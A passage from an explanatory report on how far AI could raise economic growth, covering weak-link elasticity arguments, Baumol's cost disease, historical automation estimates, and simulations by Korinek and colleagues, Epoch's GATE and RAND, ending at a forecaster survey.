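| 37% | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.59 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The rows for 33% and 37% are rough estimates of the share of GDP that goes to cognitive labour, meaning work that someone could do at a computer. Jones and Tonetti use a third. If labour earns 60% of income and cognitive work earns a little over 60% of that, the share is about 37%. With that share and a σ of 0.5, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by nearly 60%. Spread over ten years, this would add about 4.7% a year, after which the extra growth would stop, so even an unlimited supply of the work that AI does best would have only a level effect.

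Charles Jones made a similar calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. According to Conversable Economist, GDP rises by 19%, which implies a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the same replacement would double GDP.

Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. At a σ of 0.5, output doubles when the unlimited share of the economy rises from zero to 50%, from 90% to 95%, or from 98% to 99%. Growth could therefore look ordinary for a long time and rise quickly once few tasks remain to automate.

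### What happens to the freed workers

The formula leaves out something important, because it assumes that the amount of every other task stays the same. If AI does all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it can take other jobs. In the simplest case, where the remaining tasks can use every freed worker and machine equally well, the amount of those tasks rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*). Output then rises by

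(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) × (1 − s)^(−1) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If the automated tasks make up a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, output rises by 19% when the displaced workers stay idle and by 78% when they move to the remaining tasks. Even if σ were close to zero, so that the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, moving the workers would raise output by 50%.

In practice some of the remaining tasks need machines, buildings or land instead of people. Suppose cognitive work accounts for 37% of GDP, physical work for 23% and capital for 40%. If the cognitive workers all move to physical work and do it equally well, there is 2.6 times as much physical labour. At a σ of 0.5, output becomes

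1 / (0.23/2.6 + 0.40) = 2.05

times as large, compared with 1.59 if nobody moves. If the new arrivals are only half as productive as the existing workers, it still becomes 1.9 times as large. Capital is then the main weak link, and people can build more of it. Doubling the capital as well would make output 3.5 times as large.

The ceiling therefore depends on how quickly people can change jobs and firms can invest. An accountant may need years to become a good electrician, so the ceiling in the first few years would be closer to the one calculated without any movement.

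### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that performing a string quartet took as many musicians and as much of their time as it had a century earlier. Musicians' pay has still risen, because otherwise they would take other jobs, so concerts have become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects any service whose productivity grows slowly. Charles Jones (2025) considers it a possible limit on how much AI can raise growth, since growth depends on the essential things that are hard to improve.

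Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, gives farming as an example in his review of Davidson's 2021 report. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But corn is now so cheap that such harvests hardly affect GDP. Farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent.

The weak-link formula shows how fast this can happen. Suppose spending starts out split evenly between tasks whose output grows by 30% a year and tasks whose output grows by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and no workers change jobs, the economy develops as follows.

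| Years since the start | Share of spending on the fast-growing tasks | Growth over the next year | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13.7% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 22% | 6.2% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7% | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.4 |

The fast-growing tasks never slow down, but they become so cheap that they barely contribute to total growth. Someone who saw only the first year might expect double-digit growth to continue.

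Davidson accepted this mechanism in his reply to Benjamin Jones but expects very large gains before it takes full effect. Expert advice in medicine, law or engineering is scarce today, so people would value having much more of it. The table partly supports him, since output doubles in ten years. Growth lasts longer if AI keeps taking over new tasks, because each new task adds gains before those from earlier tasks fade.

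### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody can observe σ directly, and economists have more often estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues that supports an average of 0.3, and two other recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

These estimates are upper limits for σ. When wages rise, a firm can buy more machines for the tasks that machines already do, or it can give machines new tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour reflects both responses, but σ reflects only how easily the firm can use more of one task to make up for less of another.

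The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The falling share suggests that the elasticity is below one, whereas Nordhaus's singularity model requires it to be above one.

The data on computers mostly predate generative AI, however, and earlier computers could not take over jobs that need judgement or conversation. A technology that can do more kinds of work may earn a larger share even if σ stays the same. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 is more relevant here because it comes from AI coding tools, but it covers one occupation over a few months.

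Firms might replace tasks more easily when they have years to adapt. The restaurant could have customers order on their phones and collect their own food, and would then need hardly any waiters. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, as when farmers replaced an ox and plough with a tractor, but every task in their model remains essential forever. If firms can redesign production to avoid a scarce task altogether, the model overstates how much that task limits growth.

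Substituting AI for labour can also get harder over time. *AI and Scale* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, models the spread of computer vision to 23% of US firms, which account for 60% of employment, by 2035. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above one and later falls below it. Labour's share of income falls and then recovers, perhaps because the remaining work is harder to automate.

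### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much past growth came from automation. They used official data for US private business from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021 and for four other industries from 1987 to 2017. The data cover output, capital and labour, but no agency records which tasks machines have taken over.

To find out, Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, including only tasks that people could in principle do. For car manufacturing, the examples in the instructions were engine assembly and windshield installation. The AI model then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti took a simple average.

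By this measure, machines did about 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines began doing 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

Because firms tend to switch when a machine costs about as much as a worker, the productivity gain comes afterwards, if machines improve faster than people:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

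For private business, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With a capital share of 0.35 and baseline growth of about −0.1%, this gives the observed TFP growth of 1.2%.

They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no more tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, because the automated tasks would have become very cheap. At least 87% of TFP growth would not have happened.

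| Sector | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Farming | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The figures in the last two columns are minimum estimates. The losses are smaller in the individual industries partly because most of those calculations assume that new automation stops in 1987 instead of 1950.

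The results depend heavily on the AI model's judgements. If the true rate of automation was half the model's estimate, machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth would largely disappear. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, but every run could share the same bias. A team of historians working from company records could test the estimates better.

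Their method also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculations, are often easy to automate, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard to automate.

### Two simulations of future growth

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Extra output funds research, which improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Both simulations start in 2020 and use a σ of 0.3.

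In one simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in private business. Growth in GDP per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, there is no visible difference between a scenario where machines eventually do every task and one where 3% of tasks always need people. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth. If people are still needed for 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

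In the other simulation, the whole economy improves the way the computer industry has. Growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every essential task. If people must always do some of those tasks, income stays finite and growth falls from around that time.

A rough formula from the paper shows why the two differ so much:

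strength of the feedback ≈ [0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / 3%

Growth can explode if the result is above 1. An automation rate of 1.7% gives about 1, and the computer industry's rate of 4% gives about 2. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the 1.7% rate would give 1.3, enough for an eventual explosion. Even then, starting from 2% growth, the simple equation for self-reinforcing growth would put the explosion more than 150 years away.

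The first few years of the fast simulation already look wrong, because US productivity has grown at only about half the simulation's 4.2% starting rate since the end of 2019. The later years could still be a useful guide if AI eventually causes a similar break in productivity growth.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates have changed between versions. In their January 2026 draft, they found that stopping automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth since 1950, and they estimated a 19% gain in income by 2060. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February seminar, attributes about half of past growth to automation. The figures of 87% and 13% come from the March draft. Charles Jones's May slides show growth reaching 13% in the fast simulation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post, describes a version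 with 13% growth in 2040 and a σ of 0.2. Growth in the slow simulation remains low in all of these versions.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks the main disagreement is about robots. In this view, robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, after which scarce human labour will no longer limit growth. The value of σ between human and automated tasks would then matter much less. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023 and would not show such a change, because most earlier machines did one job each, while newer AI systems can apply what they learn to many tasks.

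Past automation could be a poor guide for this reason. But the argument relies partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and those tasks are mostly done on computers. These measurements are only indirect evidence that a robot will soon be able to rewire an old building or care for a confused patient at night, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect to need people for decades.

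### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas think AI capabilities are already exploding but still expect little chance of growth above 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, and have put money on growth staying well below explosive rates. In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
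2. People keep spending a lot on the things that AI automates.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Baumol's cost disease is the main reason to doubt that spending on whatever AI automates will stay high. Moll and Imas also mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them.

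The need for customers is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because whatever the economy sells becomes somebody's income. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, the owners can buy goods or build more machines. But if they save the money and firms see too little demand to invest, growth would fall short even though the technology worked. Growth of 10% a year would also require far more investment than most rich countries make today.

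Cyberattacks matter because losing an essential task can reduce output more than improving the task can raise it. Suppose payments make up 2% of the economy and σ is 0.5. Making payments unlimited would raise output by 2%, but an attack that stopped 90% of them would cut output by 15% while it lasted. Charles Jones argues more generally that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring forward its harms, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

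Not all five conditions are necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that an economy that saves 20% of its output could grow by 13% a year without any improvement in technology, provided an AI worker costs $50,000 and can do every job. Explosive progress in research would make double-digit growth easier to sustain, but cheap enough machines could produce it for a while without that progress.

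The conditions also depend on one another. Capable and affordable robots would make fast automation more likely, reduce the number of things that only people can provide, and give firms a reason to invest. If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance of holding, independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be 17%. That chance is higher if the conditions tend to hold or fail together.

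### Land, energy and time

Even robots that could do every human job would need materials, energy and land, and AI can't create more land. If land and natural resources account for 10% of spending and their supply stays fixed, output can rise at most tenfold at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. That would still allow growth of 30% a year for nearly nine years. At a σ of 0.3, output could rise only 2.7-fold, and 30% annual growth would reach that limit in less than four years.

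Unlike land, energy supply can grow as people build more power stations, so it limits how fast the economy can grow more than how large it can eventually become. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to be an important constraint after 2030. Better technology can ease both the land and energy limits by producing more from each hectare or kilowatt-hour.

Benjamin Jones points out that some services improve only if they get faster. Self-driving cars can replace drivers, but adding more of them won't get passengers across town sooner and may worsen traffic. A thousandfold improvement in travel would require a new way to travel. Jones makes a similar argument about broken bones and restaurant meals, where extra machines may add little.

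Research can also run into physical delays. An AI system might produce thousands of theories that fit the known facts equally well, and scientists would then need experiments to choose between them. If the deciding test requires a larger particle collider, they will have to wait until it is built. Better theories may reduce the number of experiments needed, but they can't eliminate them all.

### Benjamin Jones and Davidson on 30% growth

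Benjamin Jones thinks growth of 30% a year is very unlikely. Davidson had argued that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, another tenfold rise is possible. Jones objects that the size of the earlier jump depends on which ancient growth rate one starts from. If growth was once 0.03%, it has since risen a hundredfold, but nobody would infer that another hundredfold rise, to 300%, is plausible. History shows more reliably that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

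Davidson accepts much of this but argues that economists in 1600, when growth was about 0.3%, could have wrongly dismissed a future rate of 3% in the same way. He uses the comparison to show that the strangeness of 30% growth is no reason to rule it out, not to prove that it will happen.

They also disagree about how much of the physical world would have to change. Growth of 30% a year would make people roughly 700 times as rich after 25 years. Benjamin Jones thinks this would mean replacing most existing equipment, as airports and aircraft replaced stables and coaches, but within a few years. Davidson replies that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output is about $10,000 per person. If AI let everyone consume that much, output would rise a hundredfold without any new kinds of product, which over 18 years is growth of about 30% a year.

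Davidson's example shows that people would want a much larger economy, but it doesn't show that AI could supply everything in it. Anything in fixed supply would still be a weak link. Rich people spend a lot on houses in good locations and on other people's time, and not everyone can have more of those at once. If σ is 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold only if things in fixed supply made up no more than 1% of spending at the start.

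Benjamin Jones also expects political resistance. If a new form of transport replaced aircraft, airline owners would lose their investments and pilots would lose the value of their skills, so both groups would have reason to block it. Most people live in countries that don't fully use existing technology. Consumption there is often between a fifth and a twentieth of the level in the richest countries, and sometimes a hundredth. At the current pace of change, even governments in rich countries struggle to help workers who lose their jobs.

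Davidson thinks firms could get around some regulation by having AI do most of the work while a qualified person formally approves it. A country with looser rules might also grow faster, which would encourage others to copy it. Formal approval seems plausible for legal documents, but less so for medicine or transport, where someone has to take responsibility for injuries. If a doctor has to check each decision properly, the doctor's time remains a weak link. Charles Jones gives driverless cars as an example of a slow transition, still under way more than twenty years after the 2005 desert race run by DARPA, a US military research agency.

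### Demand for human service

People may also keep some work for humans even when machines could do it. They may prefer a human nurse or teacher. Charles Jones mentions that people may value art, music and sport partly because other people take part.

If half of all spending goes on such services and their quantity doesn't grow, everything else has to grow by 60% a year for the economy to grow by 30%. Bayesian Investor replies that industry can expand without these services, since factories could keep building robots and more factories. But GDP includes concerts as well as robots, so rapid industrial growth produces much slower GDP growth if people spend most of their money on services like concerts.

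It is hard to know how strong this preference will be. People who say they want a human cashier or travel agent may change their minds when the alternative is much cheaper. Services provided by people could also expand for a while as workers move in from other jobs. If these services employ 20% of workers today, they could grow at most fivefold without longer hours or a larger workforce, or about 17% a year over ten years.

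## Simulated growth paths under different assumptions about AI

Weak links limit how far AI can raise output. To estimate when output will rise, economists must also assume how fast AI improves, how fast firms adopt it and how fast they can build the computers it runs on. Depending on these assumptions, simulations have produced growth rates ranging from ordinary to above 30% a year.

### Three scenarios for the United States

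Korinek and colleagues simulated the US economy month by month up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops Claude, published the paper, and an AI developer benefits when people expect large gains from AI. But the paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios, and the lowest is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, although Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

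Each scenario has three main inputs: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those for which firms use it, and the gain per task in logs. As in Acemoglu's formula, multiplying them by labour's share gives the approximate TFP gain:

- Modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.7%
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14.4%

The table shows the full model's results for the start of 2030. The dollar figures, at 2025 prices, come from the web page that accompanied the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

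| Scenario | Tasks AI performs | TFP gain | GDP above the path without AI | GDP growth in the year to 2030 | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% | $34.1 trillion |
| Substantial | 12% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 5.4% | $36.3 trillion |
| Extreme | 30% | 13.4% | 32.4% | 15.4% | $44.4 trillion |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year. Over four years, the modest scenario adds about ten months' worth of growth at that rate. Growth in the substantial scenario is faster than the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. If only the United States benefited from AI, the extreme scenario would raise gross world product by about 8%, because the country produces roughly a quarter of it.

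GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario. Ordinary capital deepening explains part of this. In the substantial scenario, a TFP gain of 3.1% divided by labour's share would raise GDP by about 5%. The rest comes from automation, because firms install capital to do tasks that people used to do, and those people move to other work. The paper's approximate formula adds up four effects:

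5.4% (productivity) + 6.75% (automation) − 2.0% (weak links) − 1.5% (dearer capital) = about 8.6%

The full model gives 8.3%, partly because some displaced workers are still looking for jobs. More than half of the increase before deductions comes from replacing workers with capital, so the result depends heavily on how much new capital is available.

### How a level effect becomes 15% growth

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and its adoption both follow S-shaped curves, slow at first and then faster, while the gain per task rises steadily. The next table shows the extreme scenario's inputs for each year, calculated from these curves.

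| Start of year | Tasks AI can affect | Share of these where firms use it | Tasks AI performs | Gain per task in logs | Approximate TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 14% | 2.6% | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 29% | 25% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 2.7% |
| 2029 | 41% | 42% | 17% | 0.70 | 7.1% |
| 2030 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0.80 | 14.4% |

All three inputs rise together, so their product doubles in the last year. The gain in GDP relative to the path without AI also doubles, from about 16% at the start of 2029 to 32% a year later. Growth reaches 15% because half of a large one-time gain arrives within twelve months.

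The paper stops at 2030, but its formulas can be extended. If the curves continued, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth would fall from about 7 percentage points in 2030 to 3 in 2034 and 2 in 2039, even though the gain per task would still be rising. By then AI would be doing nearly all the cognitive work, and growth would depend on manual jobs it can't do. Even an infinite gain on every cognitive task would raise TFP only 2.6-fold.

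A singularity is impossible in this model because the feedback from research is weak. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so it is 32% higher when GDP is 32% higher. Because ideas get harder to find, a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%. By 2030 the stock has risen by 0.6%. New ideas make workers more productive, but they don't improve AI or widen the range of tasks it can do.

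Anthropic nevertheless expects that the extreme scenario would require AI that improves itself. The model allows for this because its assumed inputs already include any such improvement. It projects how GDP would respond to fast progress in AI, but not whether AI research would produce that progress. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low, and more than one reviewer agreed.

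### Why 15% growth doubles output in 4.5 years

Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for the extreme scenario, although an economy growing by 15% a year takes five years to double. The discrepancy comes from how the paper measures growth. Its rates are changes in the natural logarithm of GDP, so the doubling time is

0.693 / 0.154 = 4.5 years

A log change of 0.154 is an increase of 16.6%. The doubling time assumes that growth stays at this rate, which the model does not predict.

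### How much capital the scenarios need

When AI takes over tasks, firms want more capital and its owners can charge more for it. In the main results, each 1% increase in the rental price of capital raises its supply by 3%. Korinek and colleagues also tested other values of this elasticity.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Extra capital, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
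|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% | 33.5% | 9.2% lower |
| 3% | 8.3% | 32.4% | 56.3% | 9.7% higher |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% | 67.1% | 18.3% higher |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% | 82.2% | 30.1% higher |

When the supply of capital is least elastic, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario is about a third smaller, and the average wage ends up lower than it would without AI. Automation has taken tasks from workers, while the shortage of capital keeps the remaining workers from becoming much more productive.

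Even that case requires enormous investment. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years' output, or $117 trillion in 2030 without AI. The main version of the extreme scenario has 56% more, an extra $66 trillion. Nearly all of it has to be added in the three and a half years from mid-2026, which takes about $19 trillion a year, roughly half of US GDP, on top of normal investment. With the least elastic capital, the extra investment is still about $11 trillion a year.

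Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption requires more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They defend the assumption by arguing that AI runs mostly on computing equipment, which companies can finance from abroad and install within a year or two. Computing also gets cheaper quickly, and they do not model it separately from buildings or other machines, so the actual cost could be lower. But the extreme scenario requires an unprecedented investment boom as well as very capable AI.

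### Missing demand, missing robots

The model calculates what the economy could produce and assumes that someone buys it. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that workers who lose their jobs would normally spend less, which would put other people out of work. In the extreme scenario, 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Demand would therefore depend on how much of the extra income the owners of capital spend or invest.

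The same omission can make simulated growth too low in the early years, because the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centres. Several reviewers asked for a clearer warning about this.

The model also leaves out robots, so AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because an economy with capable robots would need a different model. The omission matters little for the modest scenario but a great deal for what happens after the extreme one.

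Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. There is some support for the second criticism. In the modest scenario, AI performs 4% of tasks by 2030, but Americans were already using generative AI in nearly 6% of their working hours, according to the St. Louis Fed. The two measures differ, since someone may use AI for only part of an hour's work. Still, the model has AI performing just 1.4% of tasks in mid-2026, which is a tenth of the 14% that AI can affect, a share the paper calls conservative. Current GDP data can't show which scenario is more accurate, because almost all of the difference between them arises after 2027.

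### A survey of 10,980 Americans

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about AI for the same paper. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new job. It didn't ask for a GDP forecast. Korinek and colleagues instead ran the answers through their model.

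The median respondent expects AI to do six of the eight tasks as well as a professional by 2030. The tasks range from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, which 39% of respondents expect AI to do by 2030 and 40% think it will never do. The median answers also imply that people will use AI for 40% of the tasks it can do and that it cuts the time those tasks take by about a third.

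For the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030, the median results are GDP 8.6% above the path without AI and growth of 5.3%. The middle half of the GDP results runs from 3% to 19% above that path. Anthropic's web page gives 10% for the typical respondent, probably because it uses the median answer to each question in the paper's approximate formula, which gives a little over 10%.

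The result is close to the substantial scenario, but it depends on how the survey question about AI's abilities is worded. The answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71% of knowledge work, but when the pollster asked people in cognitive jobs about their own working hours, the median answer was 27%. Using 27% for everyone would reduce the GDP gain to about 4%. The question about time saved could instead make the estimate too low, because it concerned today's AI and leaves out any improvement before 2030.

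### How GATE turns computing into growth

Korinek and colleagues assume how fast AI spreads, whereas in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) the speed depends on investment. *GATE* models the world economy as if a single planner, seeking to maximize consumption over time, decided each year how much output to consume and how much to invest in computing, AI research and other capital.

Money spent on chips and data centres adds computing power, and research makes both chips and software more efficient. The model combines these gains into "effective compute". If the world had ten times as many chips and software needed a third as much computing to get the same result, effective compute would be thirty times as large.

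The planner divides this compute between training AI and running it. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, while more compute for running it adds digital workers for the tasks it can already do. Both raise output, which pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive, and users can also add limits such as a fixed supply of land.

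When Potlogea and Ho ran the model for *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), growth passed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks, but exceeding 30% a year required automating 50% to 70% of them. They had expected weak links to hold growth back for longer.

The default elasticity of substitution across tasks is about 0.61, a little higher than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. Suppose digital workers become unlimited for 30% of tasks and everyone who did those tasks moves to the other 70%. By the weak-link formula, the economy's effective labour becomes

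0.7^(−1/(1 − 0.61)) = about 2.5 times

as large. Output can rise by the same factor once firms have built enough of the other capital. If that takes five years, growth is 20% a year. This is only a rough upper limit, but it shows that growth can pass 20% without weak links disappearing, provided that automation is fast and people can change jobs.

GATE's default settings produce growth of 23% in 2027. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI also performs 30% of tasks, and growth is 15%. The two models therefore differ less in how fast the economy grows when AI performs that share of tasks than in when AI reaches it.

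### What frictions change, and what Potlogea and Ho doubt

Epoch added three optional frictions to slow growth in the model. In the first, developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less. In the second, investors believe there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers never move to other tasks after AI automates theirs.

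With all three frictions, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, similar to East Asia's fastest growth in the twentieth century. The ban on changing jobs is especially severe. At 40% automation, it lowers the limit given by the weak-link formula from about 3.7 to 2.2 times the original labour. The ban matters less as AI automates more tasks, because fewer are left for people. Growth still becomes explosive around the point where AI can do every task.

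Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. They call growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the OECD now forecasts 3.3% for that year. They are also puzzled by the model's optimal investment in AI, which is $25 trillion in 2025 alone, or 24% of GWP. The planner invests so much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner is worth a great deal. Adding the frictions for developers and investors reduces the figure only to about 15% of GWP.

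Investors may be spending too little on AI, as Potlogea and Ho suspect, or they may know about obstacles that the model leaves out. The model's planner knows how its investments will turn out, at least in the default version, and does not have to raise money from lenders who might not be repaid. If the model overstates this investment, the whole simulated growth path comes too early, because the investment pays for the chips that automate the work. The link between automation and growth is more credible, since it depends less on how much people invest in any particular year.

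The model also omits some things that could make growth faster. It has no productivity growth outside AI, and it does not allow AI software to improve explosively while the economy grows at a normal rate. Other simplifications could make the model's growth too fast. It treats manual and office work alike, with no separate allowance for robots, and assumes that firms need no extra time to adopt AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen this century or that it won't.

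### RAND's simulations to 2045

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two extreme cases in 1,000 simulations of an advanced economy. In "Tool World", AI only helps people with their research. In "Agent World", AI agents can also replace workers and researchers completely, so that

effective workers = people + productivity of an agent × number of agents

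The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy has and how many agents each unit can run.

| Case | Mean growth per year, 2025 to 2045 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World's GDP is 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045, but a few simulations with very high growth raise the average. If each world grew at its median rate, Agent World's GDP would be only about 1.7 times as large.

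Growth of 5.8% is surprisingly low for an economy in which AI can replace everyone. In many of the simulations, the economy can't afford many agents. Spending on computing is a fixed share of GDP, between 0.3% and 10%, and the share does not rise when agents become profitable. The number of agents that a unit of computing can run varies by a factor of a thousand between simulations. This number and the spending share are the most important causes of the gap between the two worlds. Sytsma calls his range for the number of agents per unit of computing highly speculative, so the 5.8% average mostly reflects the limits he chose.

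Growth also accelerates towards the end of the twenty years, which the average doesn't show. In simulations where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World's growth in 2045 exceeds Tool World's by 15 percentage points or more (the report's summary gives 25). Replacing 10% to 50% of researchers with agents brings little benefit. All of these results assume that agents are safe and that nothing disrupts the transition. The model also has no explicit limit on energy.

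Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh used a similar approach in 2024. Like Sytsma, they assumed that AI could fully replace human labour, but they counted AI as capital and added a fixed supply of materials. This fixed supply slows growth only gradually. Suppose machines do all the work, materials earn 10% of income, people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If each dollar of capital initially produces a dollar of output a year, output grows by 18% a year at first. After capital has increased tenfold, output still grows by about 13% a year.

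### Which assumptions matter most

Until 2030, the speed of automation affects growth far more than the elasticity of substitution (σ) does. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3, the value in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, reduces the extreme scenario's TFP gain in 2030 only from about 13% to 12%. But it lowers the eventual limit, reached when all cognitive work is automated, from a 2.6-fold gain to a twofold gain. Economists who disagree about σ could therefore expect similar growth this decade but very different growth in the 2040s.

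Automating physical work would remove that limit, and a larger supply of capital would let the economy approach it sooner. Feedback from research has the least effect on the dates in the Anthropic paper, where it is assumed to be weak, and the most effect late in RAND's simulations, when agents do nearly all the research.

| Assumption | Korinek and colleagues | *GATE* | Sytsma's Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
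| σ | 0.5 | About 0.61 | Agents and people are interchangeable |
| Speed of automation | Chosen: AI performs 4%, 12% or 30% of tasks by 2030 | Depends on investment in computing and AI research | Depends on computing equipment and how many agents it can run |
| Physical work | AI does none by 2030 | Same rules as office work | Agents can do all of it |
| Supply of capital | 3% more for each 1% rise in its rental price | Planner invests 24% of GWP in AI in the first year | 0.3% to 10% of GDP goes to computing |
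| Feedback from research | Adds 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, at most | Improves chips and AI software only | Agents can become most of the researchers |
| Resulting growth | 2.4% to 15.4% in the year to 2030 | Above 20% with 30% of tasks automated | 5.8% a year on average to 2045 |

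## What forecasters, bettors and bond markets expect

Simulations show how fast output would grow under given assumptions, but they rarely include estimates of how likely those assumptions are. Surveys of experts give explicit probabilities. Bets and bond prices reveal the expectations of people who lose money if they are wrong.

### A survey of five groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups about the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and respondents had to explain their answers.

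*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, calls the participants "leading economists", but only two came from the group of very well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers had also invited. About 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference, but Karger and colleagues could not adjust for whatever makes someone willing to spend a day on questions about AI.

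Respondents gave the probability of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
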